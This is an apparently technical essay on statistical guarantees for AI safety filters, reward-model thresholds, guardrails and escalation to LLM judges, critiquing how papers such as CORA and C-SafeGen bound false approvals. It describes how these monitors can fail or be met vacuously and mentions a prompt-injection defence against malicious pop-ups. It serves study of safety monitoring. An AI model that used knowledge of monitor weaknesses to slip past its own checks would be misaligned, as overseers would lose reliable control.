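Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well a rule can do with few examples if it uses only the ranking of the scores. With n unsafe examples and a false-approval limit of α, such a rule must reject at least a fraction 1 − (n + 1)α of safe outputs. With 49 unsafe examples and a limit of 1%, that is half of them. At best, a developer can reach this figure by tossing a coin for each output, rejecting it on heads and, on tails, approving it only if it scores above all 49 examples. Without the coin toss, approving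 only outputs that score above all 49 examples gives an average false-approval rate of 2%, and the coin toss halves it. Few users would accept a system that rejects half of its safe outputs at random, so the practical remedy is to find more unsafe examples.

Luo and colleagues overstate how many examples a high-probability guarantee requires. They put the number on the order of 1/α², or about 15,000 for a 1% limit with a 5% chance of failure. That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages that is very loose when errors are rare. An exact calculation gives 299. They argue more convincingly that a marginal guarantee means more to an individual driver than to a company with a large fleet, which has to worry about many warnings failing together.

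### Calibrating on all outputs

A developer can also apply the rule to a random sample of all outputs, safe and unsafe. The loss is 1 if an output is both unsafe and approved, and 0 otherwise, so the guarantee covers the joint unsafe-approval rate. When unsafe outputs are rare, this guarantee may hold even if the reward model approves every output.

Suppose 0.5% of outputs are unsafe and the limit is 1%. A sample of 10,000 outputs contains about 50 unsafe ones. For a threshold that approves everything, the left-hand side of the rule is (50 + 1)/10,001, or about 0.5%, so the rule accepts that threshold. The joint rate is below 1%, as guaranteed, but the false-approval rate is 100%.

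The problem is even clearer with a small sample. The minimum of 99 examples now applies to outputs of any kind, and about 61% of random samples of 99 outputs would contain no unsafe ones. With such a sample, the rule approves everything, since (0 + 1)/100 is exactly 1%. A developer could therefore obtain a valid guarantee without having seen an unsafe output.

Tightening the joint limit closes this loophole, but it also removes the apparent reduction in the number of labels needed. To hold the false-approval rate to 1% when 0.5% of outputs are unsafe, the joint limit has to be 0.005%, which requires at least 19,999 labelled outputs. Finding 99 unsafe examples requires labelling about 19,800 outputs. To set the joint limit, the developer also has to know what fraction of outputs are unsafe.

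*CORA* calibrates on all proposed actions. Its gate has three parts:

- The Guardian is a vision-language model with a small added layer that outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. It sees the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, so it can tell a tap on "Cancel" from a tap on "Confirm Transfer" on the same screen.
- The Diagnostician, another vision-language model, handles the actions that the gate rejects. It explains the risk and recommends that the agent stop, ask the user or reconsider.
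- Goal-Lock fixes the user's goal at the start and treats all text on the screen as untrusted, so that a malicious pop-up cannot give the agent new instructions.

A high score means danger here, so the calibration rule sets the highest threshold for which the number of harmful actions that score below it, plus one, is at most α(n + 1).

In a test on 1,075 actions with a limit of 5%, the rule chose a threshold of 0.952. The agent carried out 90% of the proposed actions, and 2.42% of the proposed actions were both harmful and carried out. Fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 let through less harm, from 0.56% to 1.86%, and allowed 86% to 89% of actions. *CORA* presents the calibrated threshold as the best of these because it interrupts the agent least, but it is just the most permissive setting of the same gate. Calibration adds a reason to believe that this setting stays within the limit.

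The measured rates leave some doubt on that point. One is 2.42%, less than half of the 5% limit, although the rule normally gives a rate close to the limit. Large groups of tied scores could explain this, as could a difference between the calibration and test actions. Another experiment in *CORA*, with the same threshold and number of actions, gives a rate of 5.67%. The excess over 5% could be chance, but the two rates correspond to 26 and 61 harmful actions, a gap large enough to suggest that the experiments did not test the same system on the same actions.

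The guarantee does not extend to the paper's main benchmark, a set of 150 risky tasks that people wrote independently of the calibration data. On those tasks, harmful steps that the agent carried out made up 4.37% of all steps with the gate, against 3.58% for AutoGLM, a phone agent, without it. But the gated agent carried out 80% of its steps, and the ungated one only 44%. Among the steps that each agent carried out, the harmful share was lower with the gate, at 5.34% against 6.42%.

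*CORA* also reports results with 150 harmless tasks added and the harmful and harmless sets weighted equally. The gated agent's joint rate falls from 4.37% to 2.19%, and the ungated agent's from 3.58% to 1.79%. Both rates halve because the denominator doubles, though both agents handle harmful steps as before.

### A certificate for generated text

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a system that checks text as a language model writes it. A guardrail, a classifier for unsafe text, checks each claim when the model completes it. If the claim looks too risky, the system deletes it and the model tries again. After too many failed attempts, the system adds random noise to the model's internal state to get a different continuation.

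The certificate is an upper limit on the average risk of the finished responses. Kang and colleagues compute it from the average risk on calibration prompts, using whichever of two standard inequalities gives the lower limit. This calculation differs from the rule above, although the paper uses the word "conformal", and it gives a high-probability guarantee. To certify several settings at once, they divide the allowed chance of failure δ among them. With ten settings and a δ of 5%, for example, each setting could have a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing.

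The method was tested on two collections of harmful requests, with added text designed to break the model's safety training. All the certified settings kept the risk below the limit of 0.10, and stricter checking of claims lowered it further.

The method's main weakness is that it defines risk as one minus the guardrail's own probability that the response is safe. It uses the same guardrail to steer the writing and to score the result, so the guardrail's mistakes become part of the definition of harm, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with Detoxify. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the guardrail's quality. Human labels on the calibration responses would fix this, since the same inequalities hold for any loss between 0 and 1.

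The theorem's proof limits the average risk across responses, though its formula is also easy to misread as a limit on the risk of each response. The average can be 0.10 even if the guardrail gives nine responses in ten a risk of 0 and the tenth a risk of 1.

### Bounds on the opposite error

Some papers on guardrails use the same mathematics to limit false alarms, which are safe inputs or outputs that a filter blocks. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) do this for filters that detect malicious and unwanted email. They calibrate on 2,000 legitimate emails and guarantee that at most a fraction α of legitimate emails will trigger an intervention. They state that the guarantee does not cover the fraction of malicious emails that the filter catches.

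With a false-alarm limit of 1%, a fine-tuned BERT model missed 0.5% of the unwanted emails, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.5% and GPT-4o missed 43.6%. All three kept false alarms below 1% in this test, so a buyer who saw only the guarantee could not have known that their miss rates differed.

GPT-4o did so badly partly because it gave only ten different scores across the collection, and emails with the same score pass or fail together. The strictest usable cutoff flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and the next flagged 1.5%, so the rule had to use the first. When Bista and colleagues averaged three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness, they got 105 different scores, and the filter missed 26.8% of unwanted emails instead of 43.6%. The same problem affects bounds on false approvals. If a judge gives only round scores such as 0.9 and 0.95, many safe outputs may share a score with the unsafe example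 that sets the threshold, and the system has to reject them all.

Recalibrating the scores did not help either. For both Claude and GPT-4o, two common methods of turning scores into better probabilities produced the same decisions as a raw threshold tuned on validation data. With that threshold, Claude's false-alarm rate was 4.0%, four times the target. Conformal calibration lowered the rate to 0.8%, but Claude then missed 12.5% of unwanted emails, up from 6.2%.

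Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, limit false alarms in text generation. A small classifier uses the language model's internal state to estimate, for each candidate token, the probability that the finished response will be safe. If the estimate is below a cutoff, the system discards the token and the model samples another. They calibrate the cutoff on safe responses, so that the filter would interfere with at most a fraction α of the responses that would have been safe anyway.

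In this method, a *larger* α makes the system safer because it permits more interference. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations, an α of 45% raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, as judged by a language model. On another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, an α of 85% raised it from 76% to 93.5%. The guarantee places no limit on the share of harmful responses, which was measured at 6.5% on both datasets.

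An error's name doesn't reliably show which error a paper controls. Einbinder and colleagues call a needless intervention a type-I error because their null hypothesis is that the response is safe, but under the opposite null hypothesis, the same term would mean approving an unsafe response. "False positive" is just as ambiguous, since the positive class can be either safe or unsafe responses. Readers can tell more reliably by checking which examples are in the calibration set and whether a useless filter could meet the bound.

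| Method | Calibration examples | What the bound limits | A useless system that meets the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Dangerous situations only | Fraction of dangers without a warning (false-approval rate) | One that always raises an alarm |
| *CORA* | All proposed actions | Joint unsafe-approval rate | One that blocks everything, or one that allows everything if harm is rare enough |
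| Kang and colleagues | Responses to sample prompts | Average risk as the guardrail estimates it | One whose guardrail rates everything safe |
| Bista and colleagues | Legitimate emails only | Fraction of legitimate emails that trigger an intervention | One that never intervenes |
| Einbinder and colleagues | Safe responses only | Fraction of safe responses that the filter alters | One that never intervenes |

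A single threshold generally cannot meet freely chosen limits on both false approvals and blocked safe outputs. Once the developer fixes the false-approval rate, the fraction of safe outputs that the system blocks depends on how well the reward model separates safe from unsafe outputs.

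## Setting the threshold with Neyman-Pearson classification

The conformal rule keeps the false-approval rate within its limit on average over many calibration sets, but a developer usually has only one. Neyman-Pearson classification gives a guarantee for the threshold chosen from that one set. With probability at least 1 − δ, it keeps the rate of the more serious error below α, and subject to that, it makes the other error as rare as possible. The method is named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose 1930s theory of hypothesis testing treats two kinds of error unequally in the same way.

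For a reward model, the serious error is approving an unsafe output, and the less serious one is refusing a safe output. Papers on the method call the serious error "type I" and the class it affects "class 0", so developers using their software must label unsafe outputs as class 0. If they swapped the classes, the software would limit how often the model refuses safe outputs and guarantee nothing about how often it approves unsafe ones.

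### Limits instead of prices

A developer could instead assign a penalty to each type of error and minimize the expected total. The resulting rule, given in *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020), is to approve an output only if the probability that it is safe exceeds C₀ / (C₀ + C₁), where C₀ is the penalty for approving an unsafe output and C₁ the penalty for refusing a safe one. If C₀ is 99 times C₁, the probability has to exceed 99%. The rule requires probabilities that match real frequencies, and raw reward scores do not match them. It also sets no explicit limit on either error rate.

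The costs are also hard to choose. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2023) discusses a bank deciding whom to lend to. Lending to someone who defaults is worse for the bank than turning away someone who would have repaid, but there is no established standard for how much worse. A limit on the fraction of defaulters who get a loan is easier to explain and can come from policy. Costs are hard to choose for a chatbot too, since few people could say how many refusals to give a cooking recipe are as bad as giving one set of bomb-making instructions.

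### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, introduced an "umbrella algorithm" that works with any model that outputs a score. It normally trains the model on half of the class 0 data and sets the threshold with the other half. If the reward model already exists, only the second part is necessary:

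1. Score the n unsafe calibration examples and rank them.
2. For each number m, starting from 0, consider the threshold that approves exactly m of the examples. This is the (m + 1)th-highest score.
3. Compute the binomial tail V(m), the sum of C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j) for j from 0 to m, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n.
4. Use the largest m for which V(m) is at most δ. This gives the lowest threshold that qualifies, and so the fewest refusals of safe outputs.

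V(m) is the probability of at most m heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. It is also the chance that the threshold is too lenient. Let q be the unknown score that exactly a fraction α of all unsafe outputs exceed. A threshold is too lenient, meaning its false-approval rate is above α, exactly when it is below q. The (m + 1)th-highest calibration score is below q only if at most m of the examples score above q. Each example does so with probability α, independently of the others, so the chance that at most m do is V(m). If several outputs can have the same score, the chance of a threshold that is too lenient may be lower than V(m), which would make the rule stricter than necessary.

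The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the reward model. But it assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future unsafe outputs, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation. Twenty responses to one prompt, for example, would not be independent.

### Why matching the limit on the sample fails

A threshold that lets a fraction α of the sampled unsafe examples pass can have a true error rate above α. Tong and colleagues showed this on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true error rates. The scores of the two classes followed bell curves two standard deviations apart, and each data set had 1,000 examples, about half of them in class 0. They set a threshold this way for a 5% limit on each of 1,000 data sets, and only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation,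 which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better. With the umbrella algorithm, at least 95% of the thresholds stayed within the limit.

The shortcut fails because a threshold that looks right on the sample is about as likely to be too low as too high. With more data, the error rate exceeds the limit by a smaller amount, but it still does so for about half of the thresholds chosen this way.

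A separate test set does not solve the problem if the developer also uses it to choose the threshold. In another simulation, Tong and colleagues measured the error rates of many candidate thresholds on new data and picked the threshold whose rate was closest to 5% without going over. About 30% of the thresholds they picked had a true error rate above 5%.

### The smallest usable sample

The strictest threshold the algorithm can choose is the highest unsafe score, which approves none of the examples. The chance that even this threshold is too lenient is V(0) = (1 − α)^n. If that is more than δ, no threshold qualifies, so the developer needs

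(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With a δ of 5%, the minimum is 59 unsafe examples for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. (Two other minimums in the paper by Tong and colleagues are the wrong way round. A limit of 10% with a δ of 5% requires 29 examples, and a limit of 5% with a δ of 10% requires 45.)

A limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many examples, but raising the confidence adds far fewer. For a 1% limit, lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the minimum only from 299 to 459 examples.

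When dangerous cases are rare, there may be too few to meet even these minimums. Tong and colleagues applied their method to data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations came before the start of a state-led mass killing. If half of those 60 are used for training, 30 remain for setting the threshold, and with a δ of 10% no threshold can guarantee a miss rate below 7.4%. They suggest limiting the miss rate to 20%, which would keep false alarms to at most about 40% of the other cases.

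The suggested 20% comes from a plot that shows a range for the other error at each limit on the serious error. Such a plot helps a developer see the tradeoff between the two errors, but the guarantee holds for each limit separately, so a developer who looks at many limits and keeps the most convenient one should confirm it on new examples.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, avoid the minimum sample size by assuming that the features of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread. Their method is meant for problems such as a lung cancer data set with only 31 cases of the rarer type, where a 5% limit would otherwise require 59. The assumption is risky for reward models because the threshold would depend on the shape of the upper tail of the unsafe scores, where a small sample has few or no examples to test the assumption.

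### Comparison with the conformal threshold

With 999 unsafe examples and a limit of 1%, the conformal rule allows nine approvals. The table shows how the binomial tail builds up for the same sample.

| Unsafe examples approved (m) | Probability of exactly m heads | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1%, V(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
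| 4 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 12.6% | 45.9% |

With a δ of 5%, the Neyman-Pearson rule allows four approvals, because five would raise the chance of failure to 6.7%. The developer therefore sets the threshold at the fifth-highest unsafe score. The conformal threshold is the tenth-highest score, and its true false-approval rate is above 1% for nearly half of all calibration sets.

The excess is usually modest, with the conformal threshold's true rate below about 1.6% for 95% of calibration sets. The Neyman-Pearson threshold has an average rate of 0.5%, half of what the developer was willing to accept, so it refuses more safe outputs. If the scores of safe and unsafe outputs follow bell curves three standard deviations apart, a false-approval rate of 1% means refusing about 25% of safe outputs, and 0.5% means refusing about 34%.

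More examples narrow this gap. With 9,999 unsafe examples, the conformal rule allows 99 approvals and the Neyman-Pearson rule allows 83. Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, the average false-approval rate is then 0.84%, and the system in the example refuses about 27% of safe outputs.

The conformal threshold suits a system that is recalibrated often on new data. If a company draws a new calibration set every week and handles about the same number of unsafe outputs each week, its long-run false-approval rate will be at most 1%, although the rate will exceed 1% in nearly half of the weeks.

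The Neyman-Pearson rule is the better choice when a threshold stays fixed for the life of a product, when a developer reports the error rate to a regulator, or when the threshold controls irreversible actions. It can also cover repeated recalibration with a smaller δ. For a 95% chance that all 52 weekly thresholds in a year stay within the limit, δ has to be about 0.1% each week. With a 1% limit, this raises the minimum from 299 to 692 unsafe examples a week.

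### Adjusting for wrong labels

When annotators label safe outputs unsafe, the threshold usually becomes too strict. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 15% of the examples labelled class 0 belong to class 1, and the scores of the two classes are two standard deviations apart. If class 0 is "unsafe", a threshold set to approve 5% of the examples labelled unsafe will approve only about 0.6% of the truly unsafe outputs and refuse about 70% of the safe ones. A threshold that approved 5% of the truly unsafe outputs would refuse only about 36% of the safe ones.

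Yao and colleagues correct for this with two numbers. Let u be the fraction of examples labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and v the fraction of examples labelled *safe* that are really unsafe. Then

apparent rate − true rate = (1 − u)/(u − v) × (approval rate of examples labelled safe − approval rate of examples labelled unsafe).

Suppose u is 95%, v is 5%, and a threshold approves 60% of the examples labelled safe and 5% of those labelled unsafe. The correction is 0.05/0.90 × 55, or about 3.1 percentage points, so the threshold approves about 1.9% of the examples that are truly unsafe.

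For each candidate threshold, the adjusted algorithm computes an upper limit on the apparent rate that holds with probability 1 − δ. It subtracts an estimate of the correction from this limit and picks the lowest threshold for which the result is at most α. To estimate the correction, the developer must set aside some examples with each label. The guarantee is weaker than the original algorithm's, because the chance of failure is only proven to be at most δ plus terms that disappear as the samples grow.

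The developer rarely knows u and v exactly, and it matters whether its estimates are too high or too low. In one simulation, Yao and colleagues used 2,000 examples with each label, a limit of 10% and a δ of 10%. The true value of u was 95% and that of v was 5%. In the table, class 0 again stands for unsafe outputs.

| What the developer assumes | Thresholds that exceeded the limit | Safe outputs refused |
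|---|---|---|
| No label errors | 0% | 26.8% |
| Too few errors (u = 97%, v = 3%) | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| The true number of errors | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| Too many errors (u = 93%, v = 7%) | 46.2% | 17.4% |

The algorithm therefore needs figures that are certain not to overstate the label errors, so a best estimate, which may be too high, is not enough. When Yao and colleagues used estimates that were correct on average, about 20% of the thresholds exceeded the limit, twice the allowed share.

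They also tested the method on 4,601 real emails after changing some of the labels. The protected class was legitimate email, so a stricter threshold let more spam through. With logistic regression, the adjustment lowered the share of spam that got through from 27.2% to 20.5%.

Like most corrections for label noise, the method does not cover errors that depend on an output's content, which Yao and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose the outputs that annotators mislabel are mainly safe ones containing alarming words, and the reward model gives these outputs low scores. The errors would then hardly raise the threshold, and the correction would lower it too far.

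The adjustment also never raises the threshold, so it cannot make up for unsafe outputs that the annotators missed and the reward model scores highly. With only a few hundred examples labelled unsafe, having experts check each one is safer than correcting for the errors statistically.

### Several grades of harm

A developer may want a stricter limit for instructions that could kill people than for insults. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the umbrella algorithm to ordered classes, such as severe, moderate and healthy. The developer picks an α and a δ for each class except the mildest, and the method limits the fraction of cases in each of those classes that get too mild a label.

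For a safety filter, the classes could be severe harm, moderate harm and safe, with the filter approving only outputs labelled safe. Labelling a severe output either moderate or safe counts as an error, even though the filter refuses outputs labelled moderate. The limit on errors for severe harm therefore also limits how often the filter approves severe outputs.

The method needs more than a single reward score. It first labels an output "severe" if the estimated probability of severe harm is at or above a first threshold. For the remaining outputs, it divides the probability of moderate harm by the probability that the output is safe and compares the result with a second threshold.

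Setting the two thresholds separately with the umbrella algorithm would make the second too strict, because the first check already catches some moderate outputs. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the fraction of moderate examples that get past the first check, add a margin of 2/√n, where n is the number of moderate examples, and divide the limit by this sum. If 200 of 400 moderate examples get past, the sum is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so a 5% limit for all moderate outputs becomes a limit of about 8.3% for those that remain. In a simulation with logistic regression, this adjustment reduced the share of the mildest class wrongly labelled moderate from 8.2% to 4.6%.

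The first threshold affects how strict the second has to be, so the algorithm tries many pairs and keeps the one with the fewest remaining errors on held-out data. In the simulations, the results changed little once the number of examples for setting a threshold reached about twice the minimum.

On data from 864 people, ordinary classifiers gave too mild a label to more than 20% of severe COVID-19 patients on average, and in many setups to more than 40%. With α and δ both set to 20%, the hierarchical method met its targets for severe and moderate patients, and the overall error rose slightly.

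The drawback is clearer in *HNPclassifier*, a software package that also accepts scores from an existing model. In one example by Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), with limits of 10%, the classifier gave too mild a label to 5% of the most severe cases and 8.6% of the middle ones. It also gave too severe a label to 319 of the 500 mildest cases. If the mildest cases were safe outputs, the filter would refuse 64% of them. In a second example, with classes that were easier to tell apart, it would refuse 150 of 500, or 30%.

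Yang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small because, over repeated runs of the second example, the overall error rose only from 22.3% to 22.9%. But the mix of errors changed much more. The rate of labels that were too mild fell by about 15 percentage points for the most severe class and 3 for the middle one. Since the overall error still rose, the rates of labels that were too severe must have gone up by about 20 points in total across the two milder classes.

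A developer who has a single reward score and only wants to approve or refuse can use the simpler method of computing one threshold for each grade of harm and using the highest. This is the same method as for combining natural and red-team examples.

Both methods need enough examples of every grade, and the most severe harms are usually the rarest. A limit of 0.1% on severe harm, with a δ of 5%, requires 2,995 severe examples. If one output in 10,000 is severe, a developer would have to label about 30 million random outputs to find that many.

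## Letting the reward model abstain

A threshold strict enough to stop unsafe outputs also refuses many safe ones. A system can recover some of those safe outputs by letting the reward model decide only the clear cases and passing the rest to a stronger judge or a person. This approach, called selective prediction, dates back to work on character recognition in the 1950s.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides on its own, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. If the model can only approve or abstain, its selective risk is the share of its approvals that are unsafe.

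Lower coverage usually means lower risk, because the model abstains first on the decisions it is least certain about. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured this for an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When the classifier labelled 96% of the images, about 25% of its labels were wrong. At 65% coverage the error rate was about 10%, and at 26% coverage it was 1.6%. The improvement depends on how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. With a random score, the error rate would be the same at any coverage.

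### Selection with guaranteed risk

To guarantee a limit on the selective risk, Geifman and El-Yaniv search for a confidence threshold by repeated halving:

1. Rank the m labelled examples by confidence and try the threshold in the middle of the ranking.
2. Count the examples that the model would decide at this threshold, n, and its errors among them, k.
3. Find the error rate b at which the chance of k or fewer errors in n decisions is only δ′. The true error rate is above b for at most a fraction δ′ of samples.
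4. If b is below the limit, try a lower threshold, which raises coverage. Otherwise, try a higher one.

The search takes about log₂ m steps, so each step uses δ′ = δ / log₂ m. With 1,000 examples and a δ of 5%, there are ten steps and δ′ is 0.5%. Certifying an error rate of 1% then requires the model to decide at least 528 examples without a mistake, compared with 299 for one threshold fixed in advance. The procedure returns the last threshold it tried, which may have failed, so a developer should keep the last one that passed.

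The bounds printed in the paper are lower than the ones its formula gives. In one experiment with about 5,000 images and a δ of 0.1%, the classifier made about 31 errors in 3,911 decisions. The formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the paper prints 0.99%. The classifier did well, with an error rate of 0.92% on separate test images, but the experiment does not support a guarantee, at 99.9% confidence, that the error rate is at most 1%. The proof also has a gap, because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search picks each one based on errors already observed.

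### Choosing a threshold by testing hypotheses

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this gap by fixing the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. For each threshold, it tests the null hypothesis that the risk exceeds α. The p-value is the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer if the risk were exactly α. When each decision is either right or wrong, this is the binomial tail V from the Neyman-Pearson method, where n is now the number of examples the model decides.

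Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a formula for this risk. With 20 independent tests of bad thresholds, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 64%. The Bonferroni correction corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, but that can loosen the guaranteed limit. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters false claims out of image descriptions, and correcting for up to 20,000 thresholds loosened its limit from 10% to 17%.

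Fixed-sequence testing needs no such correction. The developer tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The following example sets both α and δ to 5%.

| Confidence required | Cases decided | Errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.97 | 200 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 8 | 3.4% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 14 | 9.9% |

The first three thresholds pass and the fourth fails, so the developer uses 0.95. The fourth fails even though its observed error rate is 3.5%, because a true rate of 5% would produce 14 or fewer errors about one time in ten. With the Bonferroni correction, a threshold would pass only if its p-value were at most 1.25%, and the developer would have to stop at 0.97.

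The method works because a bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The sequence must not start too high. With these limits, a threshold at which the reward model decides fewer than 59 examples fails even if the model makes no errors, and the test then stops. The developer can use unlabelled outputs to find a starting threshold at which the model decides enough examples.

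*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a simpler rule for a language model that judges which of two responses is better. It sets the lowest confidence threshold at which the number of errors plus one is at most α times the number of judgments accepted. With α set to 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all twelve combinations of judge and dataset, and coverage ranged from 25% to 98%.

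The rule does not always guarantee the limit on average over calibration sets, although they state that it does. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time, however confident it is. No threshold can bring its error rate down to 10%, so it should always abstain. But there is about an 11% chance that its ten most confident calibration judgments are all correct, in which case the rule accepts some judgments, and 20% of those will be wrong. The proof of conformal risk control does not cover this case, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Fixed-sequence testing would certify a threshold for this judge in at most a fraction δ of calibration sets.

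### Guaranteed agreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced guarantees on how often language-model judges agree with people. Its system also compares pairs of responses. It starts with a cheap model, Mistral-7B, and passes uncertain cases to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. If GPT-4 is uncertain too, the system abstains.

A model's own stated confidence was usually too high, so Jung and colleagues prompted each judge up to five times, using different examples of human preferences each time to simulate a different annotator. They used the average of the judge's probabilities as its confidence, which is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

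They set each model's threshold by fixed-sequence testing on the cases where the earlier models had abstained, and divided δ equally among the three models. If each model's error rate is within the limit, the whole system's is too, because it is a weighted average of the three.

They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 500 calibration examples and a δ of 10%. For summaries of Reddit posts, the target was 90% agreement with the majority of annotators. The system met it in 90.8% of the runs and decided 56% of the cases. For chatbot conversations, the target was 85%. The system met it in 91.0% of the runs and decided 63% of the cases, with an average disagreement of 14.2%. Without abstaining, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of these conversations.

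They also tried the GPT-4 threshold that just met the target on the calibration examples. This succeeded in only 48% of runs on summaries and 54% on conversations, similar to the results of Tong and colleagues' simulation.

The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. In one experiment, Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on responses from some chatbots and tested it on responses from others, and it still met its targets in more than 90% of the runs. However, nobody had trained those chatbots to score well with the system's judges.

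### Looking for evidence before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the idea to factual questions. A language model judges whether another model's answer is correct. If the judge is uncertain, the system searches the web, and the judge tries again with the top three results. If it is still uncertain, it abstains. Each attempt has its own confidence threshold.

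The experiment used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, with δ set to 5%. The questions were split in half at random 100 times, with one half used for calibration and the other for testing. The table shows results for one judge, Qwen3-8B, checking answers from the same model.

| Dataset | Error limit | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Average error with search | Coverage with search, corrected |
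|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10% | 28% | 63% | 8% | 1% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 20% | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 20% | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

The last column matters most for the guarantee. Badshah and colleagues got the higher coverage figures by trying every pair of thresholds and keeping the passing pair with the most coverage, but their theorem covers only a pair fixed in advance. A Bonferroni correction for the search restores the guarantee but lowers coverage on Natural Questions from 82% to 5%. They point out that this correction is very loose, because neighboring thresholds accept almost the same cases. Testing a short list of pairs, fixed in advance, in order would probably lose much less coverage.

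The main results give the average error over the 100 splits, which can be below the limit even if fewer than 95% of the thresholds stayed within it. The correct labels came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer. The system flags its remaining uncertain cases for human review, but the experiment left them out.

### Why agreement is the wrong target for safety

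These methods limit the share of wrong decisions among those the judge makes without abstaining. For a safety filter, a limit on disagreement with people can be almost meaningless. If 2% of outputs are unsafe, a judge that approves everything agrees with perfect annotators 98% of the time. It would meet a 95% agreement target without ever abstaining, even though its false-approval rate is 100%.

A limit on the unsafe share of approvals is better, but it holds only while unsafe outputs are rare enough. The earlier gate, which approved 5% of unsafe outputs and 90% of safe ones, breaks a 1% limit once more than about 15% of outputs are unsafe, although its false-approval rate has not changed. In general, if F is the false-approval rate and T the fraction of safe outputs approved, a limit α on the unsafe share breaks when the ratio of unsafe to safe outputs exceeds

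αT / ((1 − α)F).

A developer can compute this ratio in advance and watch for it in use.

### Bounding false approvals when the model can abstain

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv listed control of false-positive and false-negative rates as future work. For a reward model with a fixed score, the Neyman-Pearson threshold already limits false approvals. When the model can abstain, this threshold becomes the upper of two. An output sent to a reviewer does not count as approved at this stage, so the bound on direct approvals holds however many outputs the system escalates.

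A lower threshold, set in the same way on safe examples, limits how many safe outputs the system refuses outright. Outputs that score between the two thresholds go to the reviewer. Abstention therefore lets the system meet two limits that a single threshold could not. For both limits to hold together with probability 1 − δ, the developer can use δ/2 for each. Alternatively, the developer can use *Learn then Test* to test pairs of thresholds and certify only pairs that pass both tests.

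Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe outputs follow bell curves whose means are three standard deviations apart, and the developer wants at most 1% of unsafe outputs approved directly and at most 1% of safe ones refused directly. If we ignore the margin for a finite sample, the system has to escalate about 24% of each kind, so its coverage is about 76%.

The approval rate must be calculated over all unsafe outputs, including those the reward model escalates. In this example, the model approves 1% of unsafe outputs, refuses 75% and escalates 24%. If the escalated outputs were excluded, the approval rate would be 1.3%, and it would change with the number of escalations even if the number of direct approvals stayed the same.

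Some systems escalate when several reward models disagree instead of when a score is near the threshold. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that this can mislead because each model's scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The models can therefore give a response very different scores and still rank the responses to that prompt identically.

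### When the reviewer is also wrong

A stronger judge makes mistakes too, although escalation is often treated as if it removed the error. Xu and colleagues combined a reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. The reward model ranked 87.3% of the pairs in the RewardBench test correctly. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 91.6%. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3% on RewardBench, but only 78.9% on the hard part of another test, RM-Bench. The combined system has no guaranteed error rate.

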